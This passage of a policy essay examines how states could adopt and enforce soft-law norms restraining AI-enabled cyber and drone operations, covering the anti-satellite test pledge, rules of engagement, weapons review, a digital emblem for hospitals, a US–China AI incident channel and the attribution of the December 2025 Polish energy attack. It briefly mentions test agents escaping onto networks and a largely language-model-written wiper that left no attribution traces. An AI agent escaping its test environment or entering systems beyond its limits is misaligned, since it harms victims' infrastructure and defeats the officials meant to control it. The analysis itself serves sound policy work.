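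A written text can make up for some of this. Schelling observed that a mediator with no power can create a focal point just by making a proposal, and a published limit of 500,000 person-hours might become one in the same way, as speed limits do. But planners can only estimate the total beforehand, unlike drivers, who can check their speed as they go.

### The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests

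In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the Earth's surface to hit a satellite. It asked for nothing in return. Within two years, more than thirty other governments had made the same promise, one by one. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to join. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

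The pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests is soft law, and outsiders can observe a breach. Infrared satellites detect the launch, and radars belonging to several countries and companies track the fragments. When Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites in November 2021, American trackers counted more than 1,500 pieces. Because the pledge rules out all such tests, states need not argue about how much debris is too much, and a planner knows months ahead that a test would break it.

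The pledge also required little of the United States, which had already shown that it could hit a satellite, and the two rivals it most wanted to bind did not join. It covers tests but not use in war, jamming or lasers. It is therefore only modest evidence that states will restrain themselves, but it does show that governments can adopt a limit one at a time, without a negotiation, if the limit is clear enough.

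### Why software is harder to watch

A military can test malware on a closed network, where the test leaves no debris and foreign radar cannot detect it. The malware's owners can rewrite it overnight, so the finished tool has no fixed appearance. An outsider might eventually find an intrusion, but an intrusion for spying looks like one for sabotage.

Rivals can see a drone but not the software inside it, so they would struggle to tell which platforms carry AI and what the AI is for. Colin Kahl, in his response to Sisson, calls this problem "double-distinguishability". The same vision software can inspect pipelines or pick targets, and an update can switch a drone from one use to the other without changing the airframe. Rivals would therefore have almost nothing to check if a state pledged not to *possess* such drones.

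A norm could restrict acts that others can see rather than the tools themselves. Such acts include flying a drone across a border and spreading malware through third countries, where security companies will find it. But the rival would then learn of a violation only after it had happened. Any measure that works before use has to operate mostly inside the state that made the promise.

### From a declaration to an order

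In a public declaration, a state tells other governments that it will not take certain actions. Its own lawyers and officers can also cite the declaration when a colleague proposes one of those actions. Operators, however, follow rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may act and who must approve.

An American directive from 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, shows how such orders can set a limit. It required the president's approval for cyber operations reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. In 2018 the first Trump administration replaced the directive with one that gave the military more freedom to act, and kept the text secret.

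States could write a restraint norm into their rules of engagement. Under a norm against disrupting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), those systems would go on a no-strike list, a named official would have to approve any entry into a nuclear network for spying, and software would be instructed to halt if it detects that it is in one. A government could publish a short summary without releasing the rules themselves, confirming for instance that its cyber forces have orders to stay out of hospitals. Rivals couldn't verify the summary, but a false one would embarrass the government if the real orders leaked, as they did in 2013.

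### Legal review, and what escapes it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Many parties have no regular review procedure that outsiders can identify.

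The gap in Article 36 comes from the word "warfare". An intelligence agency that builds a tool for shutting down a rival's port in peacetime can say that the tool is not a means of warfare, and so needs no review. Yet the norm concerns exactly this kind of tool. Lawyers may review it under domestic rules, but nobody has to determine, as Article 36 would require, whether international law prohibits its use.

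A 2011 US Air Force instruction narrowed the gap by requiring legal review of any software payload intended to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, whether or not anyone called it a weapon. It exempted software intended solely to provide access for collecting data. Such an exemption could cover Volt Typhoon's access until someone used it to cut the power.

States could promise to review every tool capable of disruption, whichever agency owns it, for compliance with the norm as well as the law. An AI agent can write new code during an operation, so the program that does the damage may not exist when the agent is reviewed. Reviewers would therefore have to examine the limits set on the agent instead of its code, and repeat the review after each significant update. These reviews would not reassure other states, because the reviewers work for the government that wants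 the tool and their conclusions are usually secret. They would still require someone to check whether a tool complies with the norm before it is used.

### Notice of exercises

The Helsinki Final Act called for at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Its successor, the Vienna Document of 2011, lowered the threshold to 9,000 and lengthened the notice to 42 days. Such notice is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes military conduct easier to interpret. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, as War on the Rocks recounts in a history of these measures. According to the article, such measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but a departure from the expected pattern can serve as early warning.

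Drone exercises would suit this model. A state could announce the area, the dates and the rough number of aircraft, and a neighbour that saw sixty drones inside the announced area would have less reason to worry. If ten of them left the area, the neighbour would know at once that something had gone wrong or that the state had lied.

States need not announce cyber exercises on a closed network, because nobody else will detect them. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, they should announce tests of agents that could reach the internet. A government could give its rival the network addresses from which such a test runs, so that engineers who found an intruder could check whether it came from the test. However, a dishonest state could announce a test as cover for an attack from the same addresses. States that announce a test should therefore have to shut it down on request, which a state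 conducting a real attack would be reluctant to do.

### A marking that software can read

A red cross on a roof shows pilots that a building is protected, but malware can't detect it. The ICRC has been working with universities since about 2020 on a digital emblem for hospitals and relief organisations. In one design, a government or another recognised authority vouches for a hospital's cryptographic key, and the hospital uses the key to sign a statement that its systems are protected. Ordinary internet look-ups can find the statement. An attacker's program can fetch it and check the authority's and the hospital's signatures to confirm that the systems are protected. The designers made the look-up resemble normal traffic because attackers wouldn't check for the emblem if they feared that doing so would expose them.

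For autonomous operations, this is about as close as anyone has come to a limit that software can detect. An agent could run the check before each entry and halt on a positive result, without having to infer from file names that it had reached a hospital and without needing an officer on duty.

The emblem has drawbacks. Criminals could use it to compile a list of hospitals, although hospitals are already easy to find. A state could also mark a military server as a clinic. In wartime this would be a serious abuse of the emblem, and a few such cases would lead others to ignore it. An agent can also infer very little from a missing emblem, because most protected systems will lack one for years.

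The law reserves the red cross mainly for medical services and relief work, so a power grid or a warning radar would need a separate sign. Grid operators might welcome one, but nuclear commanders would not mark a secret cable because a sign, like an entry on a list, would reveal it. In peacetime, a state would also need a promise that software will stop when it encounters the emblem, which a soft-law text could supply in one sentence.

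### Incidents at Sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the agreement, ships must stay clear of the other side's formations, must not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers, and should use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. The two sides also give notice of activities that endanger shipping, exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review what went wrong.

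The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is legally binding, so it isn't soft law, but it has no inspectors or penalties. American officials credited it with a marked fall in dangerous encounters, though the thaw in relations in the early 1970s must have helped. It restrained how ships behaved without limiting how many either side had, and both navies wanted to keep their crews safe. The yearly meetings let officers complain to people they knew.

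The agreement would transfer well to drones, except for its definitions. It defines "aircraft" as manned military aircraft and requires a "ship" to have a crew under naval discipline. When a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and forced it down, the drone did not count as an "aircraft" under the agreement.

Cyber operations fit this model much less well. Warships near each other know of each other's presence, whereas a cyber intruder who is detected has usually failed. No intelligence service will meet every year to discuss a rival's complaints about break-ins the service denies.

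### The measures of Horowitz and Scharre

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both worked at the Pentagon, proposes a set of confidence-building measures. One is an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other forces, and how to communicate when one doesn't behave that way. Predictable behaviour matters more for these systems because crews can roughly judge each other's intentions from experience, but have no such experience with a rival's software.

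They also suggest marking autonomous vehicles, so that a destroyer's crew knows that the boat ahead may not be able to interpret a radio call. This partly solves Kahl's problem, but a state that gains from uncertainty can leave the mark off or paint it on a crewed boat. Agreements to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas are easier to check, because a drone is either inside the area or not. A disputed strait could be such an area, though its claimants may find it hard to agree.

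Horowitz and Scharre also propose that states publish how their armed forces test their systems, but not the results. A rival would learn something about how likely a malfunction is, and might adopt better testing methods itself. Another of their proposals is a pledge to keep nuclear launches under human control, which four of the five major nuclear powers have since made in some form.

Most of this concerns machines that move through shared space. For cyber operations, the useful part is the procedure for handling accidents. The most prominent attempt to create such a procedure is between the United States and China.

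### The US–China channel and dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave November as the date of the next round. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists separately from the AI channel.

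The separation matters because trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, lead the AI dialogue. If an agent knocks out a warning radar, military officers will need to talk to each other, and nobody has said whether they will be on the call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would be at each end and whether the text defines an "incident".

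There has been no public confirmation that the November round took place. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) then gave 27 November as the date for the two teams' next session.

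Shenzhen did produce a televised remark by Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the full quotation. The first limit would cover every operation discussed here, but the second might cover none of them, since states design below-threshold operations to look minor.

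The Chinese version is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's account included no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

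### What should trigger a call?

Neither government has published any triggers for the incident channel. Outside experts have suggested some to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson says anything involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

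Under Triolo's trigger, the channel would be used often, mostly for harmless incidents, because agents frequently enter systems without doing damage. Under Chan's, it would go unused until a hospital had already been knocked offline, and a silent intrusion into a radar network would not qualify. It might be sensible to combine the two, with technical staff exchanging routine messages about unauthorised entries and senior officials calling immediately about hospitals, power grids or NC3. Even a combined channel would not cover some dangers. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, although no agent had broken into any system.

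Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

### Will anyone answer?

After a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the US embassy spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had a couple of times "just rung in an empty room". In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. In February 2023 the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers just after shooting down a Chinese balloon. Beijing declined, and said afterwards that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

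War on the Rocks notes that Washington used its 1963 hotline with Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. Chinese officials seem to see such channels differently. Many American specialists think that Beijing treats communication as a reward for good conduct, and that it worries a reliable hotline would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near its coast. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to say anything before the leadership has decided what happened.

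China's record of answering American military calls is mixed. Its top general took calls from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, in October 2020 and January 2021, when Beijing feared an American attack, and the two militaries resumed talks after a summit in November 2023. China seems more willing to answer when it is worried than when it is angry. An AI incident could make it either, depending on whose agent had escaped.

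Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries should get into the habit of talking before a crisis forces them to use the hotline. Routine messages would help, because staff who handle a dozen a month know the procedure. The messages should also be useful without a reply. For example, "One of our test agents has entered your network from these addresses, and we are shutting it down" gives Chinese engineers something to check even if no one in Beijing is allowed to reply.

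## How a violation could be attributed and the norm cited

A government that admits its test agent has escaped saves everyone an investigation. States that run deniable operations send no such message, so the victim has to work out what happened and decide whether to accuse anyone. Invocation means publicly naming a norm as the standard that an operation broke. To do that credibly, a government would ideally establish four things:

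1. **The effect**: what stopped working, for whom and for how long, and that an attacker caused it.
2. **The actor**: which group carried out the operation.
3. **The state's responsibility**: whether a government ran the group, directed it or knowingly tolerated it.
4. **The intent**: whether that government meant to cause the effect.

It then names the norm and chooses a response.

Small doubts at each step add up. Suppose officials are 99 percent sure that an outage was an attack. If it was, they are 90 percent sure which group did it, and if they are right about the group, 90 percent sure that it works for a particular state. If it does, they think it 60 percent likely that the state meant to cause the damage. Their confidence in the whole accusation is then about 48 percent. If the norm doesn't require intent, their confidence that the state violated it rises to about 80 percent.

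### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution means establishing which state is responsible for an operation, but engineers, ministers and lawyers use the word for different judgments.

| Kind | Question | Who decides | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which machines, tools and people carried out the operation? | Engineers, security companies, intelligence agencies | Enough to support a stated level of confidence |
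| Political | Should the government publicly blame a state? | Ministers | Whatever persuades them and their allies |
| Legal | Did a state break an obligation through conduct that the law treats as its own? | Government lawyers, occasionally a court | No fixed standard outside court. In court, the accuser must prove the facts. |

Engineers can identify the group behind an operation with great confidence and still not know who employs it. Ministers can blame a state based on secret intelligence that no engineer outside government has seen, and Britain, France and the United States all hold that international law does not oblige an accuser to publish its evidence. The UN experts who agreed the eleven norms in 2015 asked for a little more, writing that accusations against states "should be substantiated" and that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state.

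A soft-law norm could leave the standard of proof to each government, since a breach has no legal consequences. The rules for attributing an operation to a state would best come from the existing law of state responsibility, which foreign ministries already know.

### Proxies and due diligence

The UN's International Law Commission set out the law of state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. A state is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence services do, even when an officer exceeds orders. It is responsible for what a private group does only if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own.

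The International Court of Justice reads "control" strictly. The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, but in *Nicaragua* the court held that it was not responsible for their abuses against civilians because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court declined in 2007 to apply it to state responsibility. A state that pays hackers but lets them choose their own targets may therefore avoid legal responsibility for their operations.

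European governments think Russia exploits this. The *EU Statement* (2026), which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) delivered at the UN in July, describes sponsors that keep their distance from such groups to claim "plausible deniability" and avoid their legal obligations.

The acts of an AI agent run by a military unit are easier to attribute to a state than the acts of a gang. The agent is the unit's tool, so its acts are the state's acts even if it chose the target. If the unit gives the agent to criminals who choose the targets, the case is closer to the United States arming the contras.

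Due diligence covers some cases that the control test misses. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

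France, Estonia and the Netherlands consider states legally bound to act against harmful cyber operations launched from their territory. Israel and New Zealand are not convinced that this duty is binding, and the UN norm on territory is worded only as "should". Even if the duty is binding, it requires only reasonable efforts once a government knows of the activity. The government doesn't have to monitor every network or succeed in stopping the activity.

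A victim can improve its case by sending a documented notice to the government of the country where the operation originates, which can then no longer claim ignorance. This helps when a criminal gang operates from the same city for years, but does little when an AI agent finishes within three hours, before anybody has read the notice.

### Evidence that AI agents and hidden drones remove

Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, such as their working hours, the code they reuse and their mistakes. The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites used two data-wiping programs, only one of which contained such traces. DynoWiper had a misspelt folder name, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. LazyWiper was probably written largely by a language model, and CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in it and concluded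 that it was useless for attribution.

Suppose two groups are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and investigators find a coding quirk that appears in nine out of ten of the first group's programs and one out of ten of the second's. This raises the chance that the first group did it from 50 to 90 percent. If both groups have the same AI model write their code, the quirk is equally common in both groups' programs, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

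AI agents still need servers, accounts and stolen passwords, which investigators can trace. If the attackers use a commercial model, its maker also has a record of what they asked for. If the operators of GTG-1002 had not used Anthropic's service, the company could not have described which decisions they kept for themselves. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no such record with anyone else. The best evidence of intent would be the goal and limits that an officer gave the agent, but the accused state holds that evidence.

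For drones, the most useful evidence is usually the flight path, which radar can sometimes trace back to a border. If the drone is launched covertly inside the target country, the path won't lead to a border. In Operation Spider's Web, for example, the flight paths would have led Russian investigators to trucks parked in Russia. In September 2025 drones closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours, and Danish police said a capable operator was responsible but did not identify it.

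Wreckage can supply some of the missing evidence, such as serial numbers, a SIM card or traceable electronic parts. After drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, UN investigators examined the debris and found that the missiles were of Iranian origin. This established who had made the missiles but not who had launched them. The International Court had earlier found serial numbers on mines not conclusive for a similar reason. An autonomous drone might reveal more than a mine, because its memory could contain pictures of the object it was meant to find. Images of a particular substation, for example, would show that the drone had not reached it by accident. However, the drone's makers could encrypt the memory or have the drone erase it.

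### The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers struck at least thirty Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At the farms, they loaded corrupted software onto controllers and deleted files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, which went on generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers automated at least part of this work, since the devices failed in the order of their network addresses.

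At the large heat plant, security software from the Slovak company ESET blocked the wiper. ESET found three versions of the wiper there. The attackers had apparently rebuilt it twice that day after it failed.

The attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, explains that they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and changed the passwords to lock the staff out. The staff restored the plant quickly enough that nobody lost heat or power.

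This second case shows how easily the first step of an accusation can fail. The plant's managers assumed that one of the contractors working there had made a mistake, and they reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks, and the investigation took more than three months.

Much of the evidence was gone by then. The staff had reset the turbine's controllers to get the plant running, which deleted the logs. The attackers had wrecked the device they entered through and reset the equipment behind it. But the attackers had come through a mobile router at a wind farm, and its old software kept a record of log-ins even after a reset. The mobile network's logs supplied most of the rest. Governments that want to attribute attacks could start by requiring utilities to keep copies of their logs somewhere an intruder can't reach.

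Officials described the effects inconsistently. In January, the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) counted two heat plants among the targets but reported no "negative consequences". The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the failed attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. According to CERT Polska, the 500,000 are heat customers, and losing the output of all thirty farms would not have destabilised the grid. The large plant also generates power, and British officials may know more than they have said. Still, the public evidence doesn't support their figure, and Russia could use the discrepancy to cast doubt on the rest of the accusation.

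#### Do the attributions disagree?

ESET attributes the wiper with "medium confidence" to Sandworm, the hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence service (GRU) that released NotPetya. Its reason is that Sandworm often uses wipers against energy companies and spreads them in the same way. Dragos, a security company that helped respond to the attack, names a group called ELECTRUM with moderate confidence in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, treats ELECTRUM and Sandworm as the same group in its entry *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*.

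CERT Polska came to a different conclusion by studying the servers and hacked routers that the attackers used, which largely matched the infrastructure of a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the FBI had linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska found DynoWiper too unlike Sandworm's earlier tools to attribute it to Sandworm, and could not tell whether Sandworm had taken part at all.

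ESET and CERT Polska do disagree, but less than the headlines suggested. ESET attributes only the wiping to Sandworm. It could not see how the attackers got in and allows that another group may have prepared the way. In 2025 it had seen one group break into networks in Ukraine and pass them on to Sandworm, so FSB hackers could have gained access first and handed it to the GRU. That explanation fits badly with CERT Polska's finding that a single actor carried out all the attacks described in its January report. On the published evidence, CERT Polska has the better case for the intrusion because it traced the infrastructure across several victims, but it remains unclear who wrote the wiper.

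Whether the FSB or the GRU carried out an operation matters little for legal attribution, because both are organs of the Russian state and Russia is responsible either way. The distinction matters more for sanctioning individuals and for warning the right people in Moscow.

Governments took longer than the engineers to attribute the attack. In mid-January Prime Minister Donald Tusk said there were signs of Russian involvement but no hard evidence, according to European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site. CERT Polska published its findings two weeks later. On 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack, the EU and Britain formally blamed Centre 16. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied offensive cyber operations, and that Putin had dismissed European allegations as baseless in June. CERT Polska's August report did not attribute the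 attack on the smaller plant, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, although the attackers reached that plant through a wind farm they had already compromised.

#### Which norm did the accusers cite?

The British announcement cited no norm. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's statement, urged all states to follow the UN framework and its norms but did not single one out. It also said that some of the hackers and companies linked to Russia worked under Russia's "instructions, direction or control", wording from the law on state responsibility. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) said that Russia had violated international law and "established norms", without specifying which. The EU did not name specific norms until a week later, in New York, when it cited the two UN norms on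 territory and critical infrastructure. It cited them in a complaint about states that use proxies, not about the Polish attack in particular.

A more precise norm would have helped the accusers only if it covered this attack. The attack does not meet the person-hours trigger in the earlier Draft A, because no customer lost power or heat. It would have violated a rule that prohibited the act itself, such as "do not wipe or disable the controllers of an electricity grid". An accuser could have cited such a rule in January, when the technical evidence about the controllers was already public.

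### Five cases of invocation

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of business secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The United States had charged five Chinese officers with such theft the year before, and was openly preparing sanctions in the weeks before the agreement. The security company FireEye counted about sixty network break-ins a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013, and fewer than ten by May 2016.

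But the decline began in mid-2014, before any agreement. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably reduced freelance hacking by officers. By 2018 American officials said that the theft had resumed. When the United States charged two more Chinese hackers that December, both it and Britain explicitly accused China of breaking its 2015 commitments. China denied it. The agreement deserves some of the credit for perhaps two or three years of better conduct.

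After Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails, President Obama privately told Putin to stop, and US agencies publicly blamed Russia on 7 October 2016. On 31 October the White House sent a warning over a hotline the two countries had set up in 2013 for cyber incidents. According to press accounts, the message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that Washington would hold Russia to it. The message did not cite any of the UN norms agreed the previous year. Russia's reply was noncommittal.

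Obama said later that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process. It's impossible to know whether Russia had planned any. Stolen emails continued to appear until election day, and in December Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions.

**Biden's list, 2021.** In May 2021 a criminal group thought to operate from Russia shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. At their Geneva summit in June, Biden gave Putin a list of sixteen sectors, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. He also told reporters that responsible countries must act against ransomware criminals on their territory. Both statements in effect repeated the UN norms on critical infrastructure and territory.

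Within three weeks REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, perhaps 1,500 businesses. In September another gang hit a grain cooperative in Iowa, although food and agriculture was on the list. That month a senior FBI official said he saw no sign of a Russian crackdown. In January 2022 the FSB arrested fourteen alleged REvil members, citing an American request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later and the cooperation collapsed. The arrests suggest that Russia could act against such gangs when it wanted something from Washington.

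On 10 May 2022, the EU, Britain, the United States and several other governments blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network 75 days earlier. The EU said Russia's behaviour was contrary to what all UN members, including Russia, expected of responsible states, but it did not cite a specific norm. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over the invasion, so these governments had little left to threaten it with. Its destructive operations continued, and ESET attributes an attack on Polish and Ukrainian logistics companies that October to Sandworm.

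On 28 May 2025 the Czech government accused APT31, a group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, of spying on an unclassified network at the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. It said the campaign was contrary to the UN norms and had affected an institution designated as critical infrastructure. The Czech foreign minister summoned the Chinese ambassador, and the EU and NATO expressed solidarity. China denied the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell whether the spying stopped.

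The Czech accusation also stretched the norm. The UN text on critical infrastructure forbids activity that damages the infrastructure or impairs its use, and copying a ministry's emails does not obviously do either. Governments that cite the norm in response to espionage make it easier for rivals to dismiss the norm when it is cited after an attack on a power grid.

In the case with the clearest improvement, the accused state had accepted a specific text and faced a credible threat of sanctions. The two came together, so nobody can separate their effects. The other cases offer little reason to think that citing a general framework changes conduct by itself. But these are accusations that governments chose to publicise, and a successful private complaint might never have become known.

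### Responses to a breach

If a state breaches only a soft-law norm, other states may respond only with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that would be lawful anyway. They may expel diplomats, refuse visas, end voluntary cooperation, charge hackers in their own courts or publish the hackers' tools. EU member states backed Estonia's objection when a Russian company, Positive Technologies, sought to take part in the UN cyber talks. Sanctions usually count as retorsion too, unless they violate a treaty or the immunity of foreign officials. According to Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026), the July 2026 sanctions covered nine people and four entities on the EU's list and 24 names on Britain's. All the officers whose service is named in the two announcements belong to the GRU, although the EU and Britain both blamed the FSB for the Polish attack.

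Countermeasures are different because they would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. Suppose state B's malware wipes the controllers of state A's power grid. A may expel B's diplomats even if lawyers never agree on which legal rule B broke. But suppose a treaty also gives B's airlines the right to land in A. A may suspend that right as a countermeasure only if the wiping violated international law and B was legally responsible for it. If A is wrong about either, it has broken the treaty.

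Countermeasures also may not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance. The victim should first call on that state to stop, unless the matter is urgent. Where possible, the victim should choose measures it can later undo. States disagree about whether allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, with Estonia accepting this and France rejecting it.

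One operation can break both a norm and a legal rule, so an accuser that wants to keep countermeasures available should name both. In its statement, Poland said that Russia violated international law but not how, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was claiming a violation of its sovereignty, an unlawful intervention or something graver. Governments may prefer this vagueness because naming a rule commits them to the same reading of it when they are accused themselves.

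### An independent attribution body

Under several proposals, someone other than the victim would identify the attacker. Microsoft suggested in 2016 that governments and companies create a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose experts would review the evidence and publish their findings. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND study funded by Microsoft, proposed a consortium of companies and academics with no government members, to protect its credibility.

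The nearest working example of attribution concerns chemical weapons. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted, over Russian objections, to let its staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Russia and Syria rejected the findings. The comparison with soft-law norms is limited because these investigators had a binding treaty behind them, and soil samples and bomb fragments to examine.

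A body investigating cyber operations would have more trouble getting access to evidence. Reconstructing the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant required the plant's logs, records from a mobile operator, a laboratory examination of damaged hardware and help from Siemens. An outside body would get these only with the victim's cooperation. It would seldom see intercepted communications, which are often the evidence linking a hacking group to a ministry, because governments will not risk exposing how they obtained them.

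Such a body would also be too slow for a crisis. If it took as long as CERT Polska did, it would report on an attack on a warning radar months after the two governments had decided how to respond.

A more realistic plan would give the body only the first two steps, establishing the effect and identifying the actor. It could publish what broke, how many people lost service, which infrastructure the attackers used and how confident it is in its findings. In the Polish case, it could have asked ESET and Dragos to compare their evidence with CERT Polska's and corrected the figure of 500,000 people losing electricity. Governments would still decide whether to blame a state. Smaller countries without large intelligence services would gain most, since they now have to rely on an ally's word.

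### Selective accusation

Governments mostly accuse their rivals. Western states have repeatedly blamed Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. They have said almost nothing against Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel. China likewise accuses the United States but does not criticise Russia. If states cite a norm only against opponents, other governments may reasonably conclude that it is meant to restrain only those opponents.

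This objection is strong, but silence would not be better, because planners have no reason to think about a norm that nobody cites. The political scientist Martha Finnemore and the law professor Duncan Hollis, in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), argue that accusations also help to create norms, because the accuser shows other states what conduct it rejects and invites them to agree or object. An accusation can do this even when the accused state ignores it. But if few other states join in, the accusation also reveals how little support the norm has.

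Accusers can make selectivity less damaging by giving reasons that others can test. Kristen Eichensehr's *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) proposes requiring states to publish enough evidence for others to check or corroborate an attribution. Intelligence agencies will resist, but CERT Polska published network addresses, malware samples and the limits of its conclusions without apparent harm. States could also commit to announcing the effects of every operation above a certain scale, whoever they suspect, so that their silence about an ally's operation would at least be visible. These measures would not make the United States denounce an Israeli operation or China denounce a Russian one.

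### Shifting the burden of explanation

Where intent can't be proved, a norm could require the accused state to explain itself. In *Corfu Channel*, which offers a model, the International Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act that occurred on its territory, and cannot answer only that it knows nothing. Because the victim state has no access to that territory, the Court also let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but refused to reverse the burden of proof.

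A soft-law text could adopt the same arrangement. The victim would send the accused state a description of the effect and the technical evidence that ties the operation to that state's forces, equipment or territory. The accused state would have a fixed time, perhaps fourteen days, to answer four questions. Did its own people or software carry out the operation? If so, who authorised it, and within what limits? If not, what has it found out about who did? What has it done to stop the activity? A refusal to answer would break the duty to explain. It would not count as an admission or as proof of a legal breach, so the victim could respond with retorsion but not with countermeasures.

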